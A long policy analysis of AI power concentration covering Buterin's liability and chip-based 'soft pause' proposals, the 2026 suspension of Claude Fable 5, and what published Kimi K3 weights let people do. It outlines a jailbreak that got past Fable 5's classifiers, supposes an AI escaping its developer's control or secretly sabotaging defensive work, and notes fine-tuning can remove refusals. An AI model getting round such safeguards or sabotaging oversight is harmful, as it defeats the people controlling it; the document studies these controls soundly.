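Buterin says he prefers armoring the sheep to hunting down the wolves. Hunting down attackers usually means that a central power watches everybody, and he fears that a powerful AI could take over such a system and use it to attack. Many separate local defenses would be harder for it to capture. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that societies do not always have the choice. They deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because body armor for everyone is not feasible. He would decide case by case, which seems right, because clean air is worth having even without an attack, while protection against a weapon that nobody has invented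 yet is difficult to plan.

Buterin's support for open weights is similarly qualified. He argues that defense is hopeless mainly when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, so it is important that the technology spreads. This is his reply to the many people who oppose open weights because they consider defense hopeless. Kokotajlo, who disagrees with him about much else, accepted this argument. But Buterin also says that speeding up the most capable AI does not become good just because the work is open source.

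### Liability before switches

Critics of the first essay told Buterin that superintelligence might be only a few years away, too soon to build all these defenses, so governments would also have to slow down dangerous work. He called this the most compelling objection he had received. His first answer in *d/acc* is legal liability, so that people who cause harm with AI can be sued.

He would place liability first on users, since they decide what to do with a model. If developers were liable for everything their customers did, they would have reason to spy on those customers or refuse to serve whole countries. But many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would also make companies liable if they develop AI or offer it as a service. He also suggests extending liability to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, so that they have a reason to secure it. A power company, for example,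 would have a strong reason to repair its systems, but it could also be sued after being the victim of a break-in.

Buterin described part of this approach as a tax on control. A developer may build something it does not control, but if it keeps control, the law can require it to use some of that control for public purposes. A company with a kill switch would then have duties that a company without one would not have. A developer could avoid these duties by publishing the weights, but Buterin was not very worried about this because he expected the most powerful models to stay closed.

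### The soft pause, step by step

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support a "soft pause." This would cut the computing power available worldwide by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment, so that people had time to prepare. One way to do it relies on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. It would work like this:

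1. Manufacturers build a trusted chip into new industrial-scale AI hardware. Laptops and other consumer devices do not get one.
2. Three major international bodies each hold a signing key. At least one of the three has no military ties.
3. Once a week, each body issues a signature that approves the next week's operation. The signatures do not name any particular machine.
4. Every machine goes online, and its chip checks for all three signatures.
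5. If the chip finds them, the machine runs for another week. If even one is missing, it stops.

Buterin adds that the chip could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep jointly. This would prevent the three bodies from secretly passing signatures to a machine they favored.

Suppose 50,000 registered machines in 40 countries are running under an approval that expires at midnight on Sunday. Two of the three bodies sign for the coming week. The third refuses because it has seen evidence that an AI system is trying to escape its developer's control. At midnight, all 50,000 machines stop. The other two bodies cannot keep a favored company's or army's machines running, because approval requires all three signatures and applies to every registered machine in the world. If the third body signs on Wednesday, all 50,000 can start again.

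Unlike a host, these bodies could not single out one newspaper or rival firm. If one withheld its signature, it would shut down its allies and the whole AI industry along with its target, and everybody would know within a week.

The lack of exceptions is a large part of the appeal for Buterin. He thinks militaries are the most likely source of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI, and that governments exempt their own militaries from safety laws by default. A law that orders data centers to close can exempt the military, but a signature that works for every machine or for none makes such an exemption very difficult.

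The chip would also stop a machine regardless of which model was on it. A company running downloaded weights in a data center would be cut off at the same moment as the customers of a hosted model. The soft pause would restore some of the control that developers give up when they publish weights, without returning any of it to them. But nobody could use it to recall one faulty model without stopping the others, and a small model on a home computer would keep running.

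Requiring all three signatures would also let a government that captured one signatory, or a thief who destroyed one key, halt industrial AI everywhere. A country with few data centers would lose little from a halt, so if it had influence over a signatory, it could threaten to withhold approval until it got something it wanted. The pause can also take up to a week to begin, much longer than OpenAI needed to roll back GPT-4o. Hardware made before the scheme would not have the chip.

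Buterin admits that the plan has holes and calls it a stopgap. He expects laptops to be able to do in about five years what supercomputers can do today, and he does not want chips of this kind in laptops. A pause therefore only provides time to build defenses.

### Limits on uses, not on users

Buterin drew a related distinction for the models themselves in October 2026, when he supported Moonshot AI's decision to leave advanced offensive hacking skills out of the training data for its Kimi 3.1 model. He wrote that discriminating between uses is much less serious than discriminating between users, as iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* reported. If developers and governments restrict users instead, he fears identity checks for every interaction with AI, and a society with second-, third- and fourth-class citizens whose access depends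 on their credentials and nationality. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order restricted users by nationality, barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models.

A limit that applies to everybody restricts people with good reasons to cross it, such as a hospital's security team that wants to test its own network. With an open-weight model, the team could try to add the missing skill by fine-tuning, but so could a criminal.

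Buterin is also reluctant to depend on hosts at all. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), he writes that he is deeply scared of people getting used to feeding their entire lives to cloud AI, and he describes a setup that runs models on his own hardware wherever possible.

He has a stake in decentralization. He helped create Ethereum, whose supporters value it, and several of his proposals use blockchains. But iProUP reports that he is betting about 90 percent of his wealth on AI not destroying the security of cryptocurrency, so he would lose heavily if he turned out to be wrong about cyber defense.

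### Resilience without superintelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar preference from a very different forecast. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations are slow to adopt even useful inventions. They favor resilience, which makes society better at withstanding and recovering from harm whatever its cause, over nonproliferation, which keeps powerful AI in a few hands.

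Like the signatories of the July 2026 letter, they warn of single points of failure. They expect nonproliferation to create these by leaving many organizations reliant on the same few models. They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse through safeguards built into the model. A request for a polite email about an unpaid invoice could come from an accountant or a fraudster, and the model cannot distinguish between them. They would put most of the defenses in places such as email filters and banks' payment checks, where more context is available.

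The case for such outside defenses is persuasive for fraud, where banks get many chances to notice a pattern and can often limit the loss. It is much weaker for an engineered virus, because there may be no check between the laboratory and the first patient comparable to a bank's checks on payments.

In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist and investor Naam (2026) favors spreading AI widely because it gives defenders the tools to secure their own sites. But he says that several competing closed providers are already far less risky than one laboratory alone, and that open weights reduce the risk further. He says he would change his mind if he had good reason to believe that a single model could pose a material risk of extinction.

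### Whether defenses can arrive in time

D/acc and the resilience argument both depend on defenses being ready before attackers gain the abilities they are meant to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption provides that time. But slow adoption may hurt defenders most, since a hospital needs a budget and staff training before it can replace its software, while a criminal can start using new tools without them. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that resilience is still the safer choice under uncertainty because it helps whether AI advances quickly or slowly, and that restricting access to AI would also deprive defenders of it.

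Timing is a bigger problem for Buterin because he takes fast progress more seriously. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced delusions before such delusions appeared. He added that even Covid had not led governments to shut down risky virus research. Anyone who expects society to prepare for an unprecedented disaster needs to explain why it prepares so poorly for familiar ones.

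Another objection is that the AIs used for defense might not be trustworthy. Buterin wants everyone to have a local AI that is loyal to its user and can warn against manipulation. Kokotajlo answered that in his scenario nobody learns in time how to make AIs loyal. Abram Demski, another commenter, added that the most capable AIs would be designing the protective technology, and could do the work badly if they were secretly hostile. Having hundreds of developers might not help if they all trained their models with similar methods and data.

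Buterin replies to some of this in *My response to AI 2027*. He concedes that many of his countermeasures are unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world. But he argues that if the strongest AI can cover prairies with factories by 2030, as the AI 2027 scenario assumes, the second-strongest could surely install lamps and air filters. He also argues that protection need not be complete, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that was likely to fail even partly.

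The first reply depends on how far behind the second-strongest AI is and whose side it is on. Kokotajlo feared that a lag of six months would be too long. Tom Davidson, a researcher who took part in the discussion, countered that even a very capable AI would need years to build factories and other physical equipment, which would give others time to catch up. Neither could prove his case, since the scenario was fictional. Kokotajlo did accept that slower progress would leave more room for defenses, and Buterin had written that superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three, and less dangerous still in thirty.

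Buterin therefore has strong reasons to want a pause, and in July 2025 he still thought a treaty on the most advanced hardware was probably the best way to slow risky development. Dobler's *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Buterin considered putting a brake on AI hopeless. He may have meant a general slowdown rather than an emergency switch, so this does not show that he has abandoned the soft pause. A few weeks later he criticized Plan C, a proposal for safety-minded laboratories to get ahead of less trusted rivals and then press for a worldwide halt. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he warned the plan could create mistrust among those laboratories and called instead for stronger defenses and wider access to open-weight models.

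In October he had written that the world needed as much time as possible to check old code and harden its systems before the most powerful cyberattacks arrived. If nobody can agree on a pause, hospitals and water companies will have to do that work while the models available to attackers keep improving.

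## Withdrawn access in practice: the 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

Buterin's soft pause is only a proposal, but in June 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its newest models worldwide after the US government restricted who could use them. The episode tests the first three premises of the power-concentration argument: that a kill switch gives its holder power, that few firms hold one and governments can direct those firms, and that other checks are unreliable.

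### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to its Project Glasswing partners, a small group of trusted organizations, to find and fix weaknesses in software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. It set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

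Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

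According to a company source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had switched both models off for all users. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

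### What set off the order

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that it could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic responded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known.

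Anthropic later repeated the work in Amazon's report with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one of them, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was assessing its own product, however, and a great deal of money depended on the result. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and largely agreed with the company. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question that defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to what they found.

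A second dispute concerns what happened before the letter. Sacks said that officials told Anthropic about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. People close to Anthropic describe a sudden ultimatum with no details of the threat, and say the government had known about the launch in advance and had not objected.

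The jailbreak may not have been the main reason. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) describes a copy of the letter, in which Lutnick expressed fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more.

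The fullest official account came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told a House committee, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to another office in the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center has tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agrees that both are extraordinarily strong.

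Perhaps both explanations are partly true. Officials who already worried about China would have taken Jassy's warning more seriously. His call probably also determined at least the timing of the order, which came one day later.

### Whether fewer people could have lost access

Lutnick's letter did not bar Americans from using Fable 5, but Anthropic cut them off because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic was already keeping foreign adversaries out, as Axios noted, and had barred firms under Chinese control in September 2025, but it could not determine an employee's citizenship from a company's ownership.

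The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains the difficulty in National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Companies build models into their own software, which often sends requests automatically, sometimes on behalf of foreign staff or contractors. An American bank could be a lawful customer and still pass on a request from a Canadian analyst in its New York office. Anthropic would have needed every such customer to sort its employees by nationality on a Friday evening.

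A complete shutdown of Fable 5 was hard to avoid that night, though with a few weeks' notice Anthropic might have asked American customers to prove who they were. Its explanation is weaker for Mythos 5, which only a small number of known organizations had. The difficulty there was more legal than technical, because those organizations also employ foreigners. On June 26 the Commerce Department removed the license requirement for a list of approved organizations. The letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) extended the exemption to "deemed exports," the legal term for giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. So a narrower arrangement was workable two weeks later, once the government agreed to it.

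Rozenshtein, a law professor, calls the practical effect of the June 12 order a global kill switch, though neither the officials nor the company had quite asked for one. Officials restricted foreigners' access to the model, but the company could not identify which users were foreigners, so everyone lost access.

### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. That day, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. According to press accounts, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model, and by Tuesday the talks had stalled.

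The government eventually accepted a lesser measure, a new Anthropic classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. But the classifier also stops ordinary programming requests more often, and Anthropic passes those to Opus 4.8. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future releases, according to 9to5Mac. In its own announcement, the company offered designated agencies earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for government testing. Not all of this was new, since Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years. But the company was in a weak bargaining position, because its best product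 was switched off and it had recently filed to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $965 billion.

### A switch in the wrong hands, or a switch that worked

Critics of central control can point out that a government sent a private letter to one company, and within hours people all over the world lost a product they had been allowed to use that morning. The government published no evidence and held no hearing, and Kessler confirmed that it did not have other departments review the decision.

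Defenders of recall will point to what happened next. If Amazon had found a reliable way to make Fable 5 break into banks, Anthropic could have stopped the model that night, spent two weeks on a better classifier and installed it for every user at once. If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, neither Lutnick's letter nor a new classifier would have protected anyone from the copies already downloaded.

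The defenders are right about what recall made possible, but it is much harder to say whether recall was needed here. If Anthropic's tests were sound, anyone who wanted the same help during those 18 days could have gotten it from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7. A larger danger might have justified a shutdown, but the containment would still have been temporary. *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) recommends assuming that the other frontier models are no more than a few months behind.

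Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak that led to actual harm. That statement reflected what one company knew three days after launch, and the shutdown added nothing to that knowledge. The suspension might have prevented an attack if someone was about to use Fable 5 for one, but the following weeks would have looked the same if no one was.

The suspension also hurt security. Organizations had been using Mythos 5 to repair software, and Axios reported that losing it had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. Whether the order made anyone safer on balance depends on how many attackers it stopped and how many repairs it delayed, and nobody has published either number.

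Much of the criticism came from people who want someone to have a switch. Amodei was one of them. Two days before the letter he had called for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified outsiders, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes, and he thought the government should be able to block a model that failed. The writer of Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a supporter of AI oversight, objected that there were no rules about who could turn off such a model or on what evidence. Only ten days earlier the White House had chosen a voluntary system of review before release. (Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require frontier companies to maintain the technical ability to shut their models down.)

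### How much power the switch gave

The case supports premise 1 less than the headlines suggest, at least for users. Fable 5 was only three days old, so hardly anyone can have rebuilt a business around it, and its users still had Opus 4.8 and the products of Anthropic's rivals. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that customers in the cyber and technology industries were frustrated, but frustration falls well short of subjection. Showing what a switch can do to people who depend on a model would require turning off one that hospitals and banks had used for years.

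The government gained more power over Anthropic than over its customers, and it also gained some over other developers. S&P Global reported that Kessler told the House committee that developers who skip the voluntary route now know his bureau can restrict their models. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that this was a "de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that no company would dare to cross the White House.

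Of the premises, the episode best supports Premise 2, since one letter to one company was enough to remove a model worldwide. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that by July 1 the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Amazon's role adds a complication that the open-weight advocates did not foresee, because a large company does not need its own switch if it can call an official who is able to order another company to use theirs.

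Anthropic did resist at first, letting the 90-minute deadline pass and acting only when it had a formal order with penalties attached. But when the government asked it a few weeks earlier to cut off Mythos access for a single telecommunications company, it did so quickly, a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan. Other news reports identified the customer as South Korea's SK Telecom, which officials reportedly suspected of ties to China. SK Telecom denied that there was any basis for the suspicion.

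This smaller case is in some ways more troubling than the Fable 5 shutdown. Anthropic's blog post about the shutdown was read around the world within hours, and 80 experts had signed a letter by Sunday. The telecommunications company lost its access because of a request, and the public learned of it only through the larger dispute. The request may have been justified, but nobody outside could examine the evidence, and the customer had no obvious place to appeal.

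### Law, contract and competition as checks

The legal basis for the June order was doubtful. Export law covers the release of technology to foreigners, and users of a hosted model receive only its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat those answers as a release of the model. It also finds it odd that Lutnick took a rule about military intelligence users in a short list of countries and applied it to every foreigner. Rozenshtein observes that the House of Representatives would hardly have needed to pass a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access if the law already covered it. He nevertheless considers the government's authority at least plausible, because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology.

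The weakness of the legal case did not help users on the night of June 12, because a company facing criminal penalties will usually obey first and argue later. A legal technology company sued on June 23, and members of Congress wrote to Lutnick and questioned Kessler, but the controls ended through negotiation. Rozenshtein thought the government had its own reason to settle quickly, since a long ban on a leading model could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry.

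Premise 3 is partly right. None of the usual checks prevented the shutdown, and competition could not do much against a government with authority over all the leading American developers. Still, public criticism and self-interest ended it after 18 days. Advocates of irrevocable publication must show not only that checks are slow, but that the abuse they fail to stop is bad enough to justify giving up recall forever. The temporary loss of a new product does not meet that standard.

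Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon shows that a contract can restrain a government, though the company lost government business as a result. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose," but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's models. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk," which barred defense contractors from using its models for government work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

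In this case, the government gave up access rather than accept the developer's conditions, and the military did not get Anthropic's models for the two uses Anthropic had refused. If Anthropic had published the weights, the Pentagon could have downloaded them and ignored the exceptions, or at worst faced a lawsuit. Open-weight advocates rarely count this against their argument. They fear a government that controls the developer, but a developer that keeps its weights can also refuse the government, and publishing them would end that power along with the dangerous ones. The refusal hurt Anthropic, and it protects the public only to the extent that other suppliers also refuse.

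Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that several observers saw the June export controls as further punishment of Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated them. Others blamed Anthropic's own publicity. The security researcher Peter Girnus remarked that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it eventually. If officials acted out of resentment, the case is a clear example of the abuse that Howard and Zuckerberg worried about, but the officials' motives remain a matter of inference.

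### Reactions outside the United States

Foreign governments and companies had sought access to Mythos since Anthropic announced the first version in April, because they wanted to find security holes in their own software before attackers did. The June order treated them all alike. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, pointed out that the order banned Britons from the best American models while the administration favored exporting advanced AI chips to China.

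Five days after the shutdown, Amodei urged leaders at the G7 summit in Évian to "resist the temptation to splinter" in regulating AI. In Seoul, Anthropic's head of international business told reporters he was very confident that the models would be back within days. OpenAI's Sam Altman renewed his call for an American-led system in which Western governments would adopt common standards in return for shared access to the technology. Under that system, allies would still rely on a promise of access from Washington.

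Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, wrote in July that lifting the controls could not undo the damage, because potential customers, above all in Europe, had learned that relying on American frontier models for anything essential might be unwise and that they needed at least a fallback. According to a Financial Times report that Kahn cites, advisers to Andy Burnham, then the likely next British prime minister, were working on a strategy to reduce the country's dependence on large American technology companies. The strategy also covered data centers, worker retraining and support for domestic firms, so it was probably not a response to the suspension alone.

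These reports describe moods and drafts and do not show how many customers left. Leaving is also awkward. More companies, including some in the United States, began to talk about open models, but Kahn notes that the most capable ones were all Chinese. A company that downloads one no longer has to worry about a host cutting off its access, but the US government might forbid American companies to use Chinese models.

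## Whether published weights spread power

The suspension of Fable 5 gave companies a good reason to want a model that nobody else can withdraw, and published weights do provide one. But premise 4 of the power-concentration argument is broader than that. It holds that publication removes the developer's power, and a leading developer can do much more than cut people off. Four powers are worth separating:

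- keeping a model in use, whatever its developer wants
- changing how the model behaves
- building the next model
- holding the most capable model in existence

People who download the weights and have enough hardware get most of the first two. The last two depend on chips, data and skilled staff, which nobody can download.

### The hardware Kimi K3 needs

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is one of the largest models anyone has published. The company introduced it on July 16, 2026, but did not release the weights until July 27 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). During those eleven days, Moonshot could have withdrawn the model, as any host can.

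Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. To run the model at a useful speed, a computer has to keep all of them in the fast memory of its accelerators, the specialized chips that do the calculations. If each accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, holding the weights takes 18 accelerators.

The real files are somewhat larger, because the storage format adds a scaling factor for each small group of weights and probably keeps some parts of the model at higher precision. Hyperstack, a cloud company, measured them at 1,560.94 gigabytes. Holding them in memory takes 20 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each, which leaves only 39 gigabytes for the text the model is working on.

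Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or a piece of one). It contains 896 groups of weights called experts and selects 16 for each token. This greatly reduces the computation needed but not the memory, since the next token may need different experts.

In practice, people use newer accelerators with more memory. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report on Hugging Face, describes a working setup of two machines with eight accelerators each. NVIDIA (2026) tested the model on eight of its more recent GB300 chips. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), presumably to serve many users.

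All of this is out of reach for an individual. A good gaming card has 24 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 66 cards to hold the files. Individuals can run smaller models instead. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

A university could buy the two machines for several hundred thousand dollars, since accelerators of this kind usually cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Its researchers would then share one running copy. A state with 16,000 of the same accelerators could run 1,000 copies at once. All three can download the same file, but what they can do with it depends on how much hardware they have.

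### Renting the machines

Anyone who cannot buy the accelerators can rent them. Lambda, another cloud company, publishes instructions for running one copy of Kimi K3 across 16 of its chips. The customer chooses the model and can modify it, and Moonshot cannot interfere. But Lambda can close the customer's account, and the American government might order it to, so someone else can still switch the model off.

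This switch is weaker than Anthropic's was in June, when a customer who lost Fable 5 could not get it anywhere else. If Lambda cut off a hospital running Kimi K3, the hospital could run the same model with another cloud company. Copying the model's 1.56 terabytes over a one-gigabit connection takes about three and a half hours, though finding 16 free accelerators may take longer.

The hospital would have more trouble if its government gave the same order to every cloud company in the country. It would then have to rent computing abroad, which the law might also forbid. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing for critical workloads. Countries adopt such rules partly to depend less on foreign companies, but the rules also leave users with fewer providers to turn to when the pressure comes from their own government.

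### Changing a model and building the next one

Lv reports that users may modify and fine-tune Kimi K3. The license for the weights is more restrictive than the licenses for the code Moonshot published with them, according to *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party research notes. Hardware is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the license.

Retraining all of a model's weights takes far more memory than running it, because the computer must also store a correction for each weight and a history of earlier corrections. At 16 bytes per parameter, a common rule of thumb, Kimi K3 would need almost 45 terabytes, the memory of 560 80-gigabyte accelerators. The university's two machines have about 2.3 terabytes in total. Most people therefore leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. This is often enough to teach a model a company's vocabulary or to stop it refusing requests,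 but it works poorly for adding a major new ability.

Building a successor is much harder. Moonshot published a technical report and some of its training software, which will help other laboratories, but it did not publish its training data. NVIDIA lists the amount of text and how it was collected as undisclosed.

Computing power is an even larger barrier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train an earlier and smaller model, Kimi K2.5. The university's 16 accelerators can each do at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and might average 40 percent of that in training. At that rate, they would need about 29 years to repeat the work, even with no failed experiments.

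Someone who has Kimi K3 starts ahead of someone who has no model, because they can train a new model on its answers, which is called distillation. But they still need machines and staff, and a model trained mainly this way is unlikely to be much more capable than Kimi K3.

| Who downloads Kimi K3 | Keep using it | Change it | Build a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | On rented machines only; smaller models at home | Light changes, mostly to smaller models | No |
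| University | Yes, one copy or a few | Light changes | Only much smaller research models |
| Large state | Yes, thousands of copies | Yes, including full retraining | Only if it also has the data and staff |

### How far open models lag behind

None of the three gets the most capable model by downloading one unless the best model is open, and in 2026 it has not been. Epoch AI compared open and closed models using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when no model was clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

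That method favors open models. Epoch resampled its benchmark data many times to allow for uncertainty in the scores, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months. Kimi K2.6, for instance, came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, above the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5 but below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached five months earlier.

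Epoch had found an average lag of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap has not been closing on this measure. The true gap may also be larger. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones, and that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models. According to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The analysis also notes that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which would make the models look worse in private tests than they are.

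Epoch's later estimates of the lag are longer. In September 2026, open models trailed by about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of IKEA furniture. In October, they trailed by six to seven months on cyber tasks.

Mozilla's July 2026 report *State of Open Source AI* gives a more optimistic figure, an average performance gap of only 3 percent. This figure compares benchmark scores rather than dates, and an average can hide large differences. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, points to Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether a model can carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 percent, and the best open model in Mozilla's comparison scored 67.9 percent. Less than three months after GPT-5.5 came out, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which NVIDIA's page lists at 88.3 percent. That score comes from the developer, but if it is right,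 a single release can close a large gap on one benchmark.

A lag of four to seven months matters more for some uses than for others. A hospital that summarizes patient records loses little by using a model that was the best several months ago. The lag matters much more to a company that uses its newest model to design the next one, or to an intelligence agency looking for security flaws before anyone can fix them. Premise 4 is therefore sound when applied to the dependence on suppliers that Zuckerberg described in 2024, but weak when applied to Jeremy Howard's main worry, the gap between a company's own staff and everybody else.

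### Who uses open models and who earns from them

Mozilla also reports that open models account for roughly a third of AI usage but only 4 percent of the revenue. Both figures should be read with caution. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* (2026) explains that the usage figure is a share of the tokens that pass through OpenRouter, a service that forwards developers' requests to hundreds of models. Nagle's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (2025) reports that OpenRouter handles nearly 1 percent of global spending on API access to language models. Developers who use such a service like to shop around, so they may choose open models more often than most customers do.

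The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same Mozilla report but gives open models' share of usage as 20 percent. Nagle and Daniel Yue had earlier found that closed models had about 80 percent of usage on OpenRouter and 96 percent of revenue, leaving open models with about 20 and 4 percent. Mozilla's 4 percent probably comes from their work. If so, it should be compared with the older usage figure of 20 percent, and comparing it with "a third" exaggerates the gap between open models' usage and revenue.

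Usage also changes fast. A Mozilla opinion piece in Fortune (2026) cites a study by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenRouter in which open models' share rose from 1 or 2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent by mid-2025. Asplund reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open models alone had passed 50 percent by the summer of 2026.

Even a share of 50 percent would be weak evidence of who controls the models. The requests go to hosting companies, so the people who send them don't control the switch. But several companies can host the same open model, so users can change hosts without changing models. People who run a model on their own computers are more independent, and OpenRouter's figures don't include them.

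Mozilla's other main source is a survey of developers by the research firm SlashData. Mozilla puts the number of respondents at more than 950, while Carey gives 1,494. Of these developers, 79 percent use open models, but only 51 percent have put one into a working product, while 63 percent have done so with a closed model. SlashData's Álvaro Ruiz Cubero blames missing tools and support more than model quality.

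The revenue share affects who can build the next model. Part of the gap reflects lower prices, which benefit users. Nagle found that closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average. But a publisher that earns little from its models needs another way to pay for training. Nvidia has chip sales and Meta has advertising, while a publisher without such a business depends on investors or a government.

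### Control outside the weights

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) that the debate over weights already misses the main issue, because control is moving to the harness. The harness is the software that connects a model to its users and determines what the model can access, remember and do. One developer could use an open model to build a scam-call operation, and another could use the same model to build a nurse's advice line. As models become cheaper and easier to swap, Krikorian expects the companies that own the harnesses to have more power over users than the companies that own the models.

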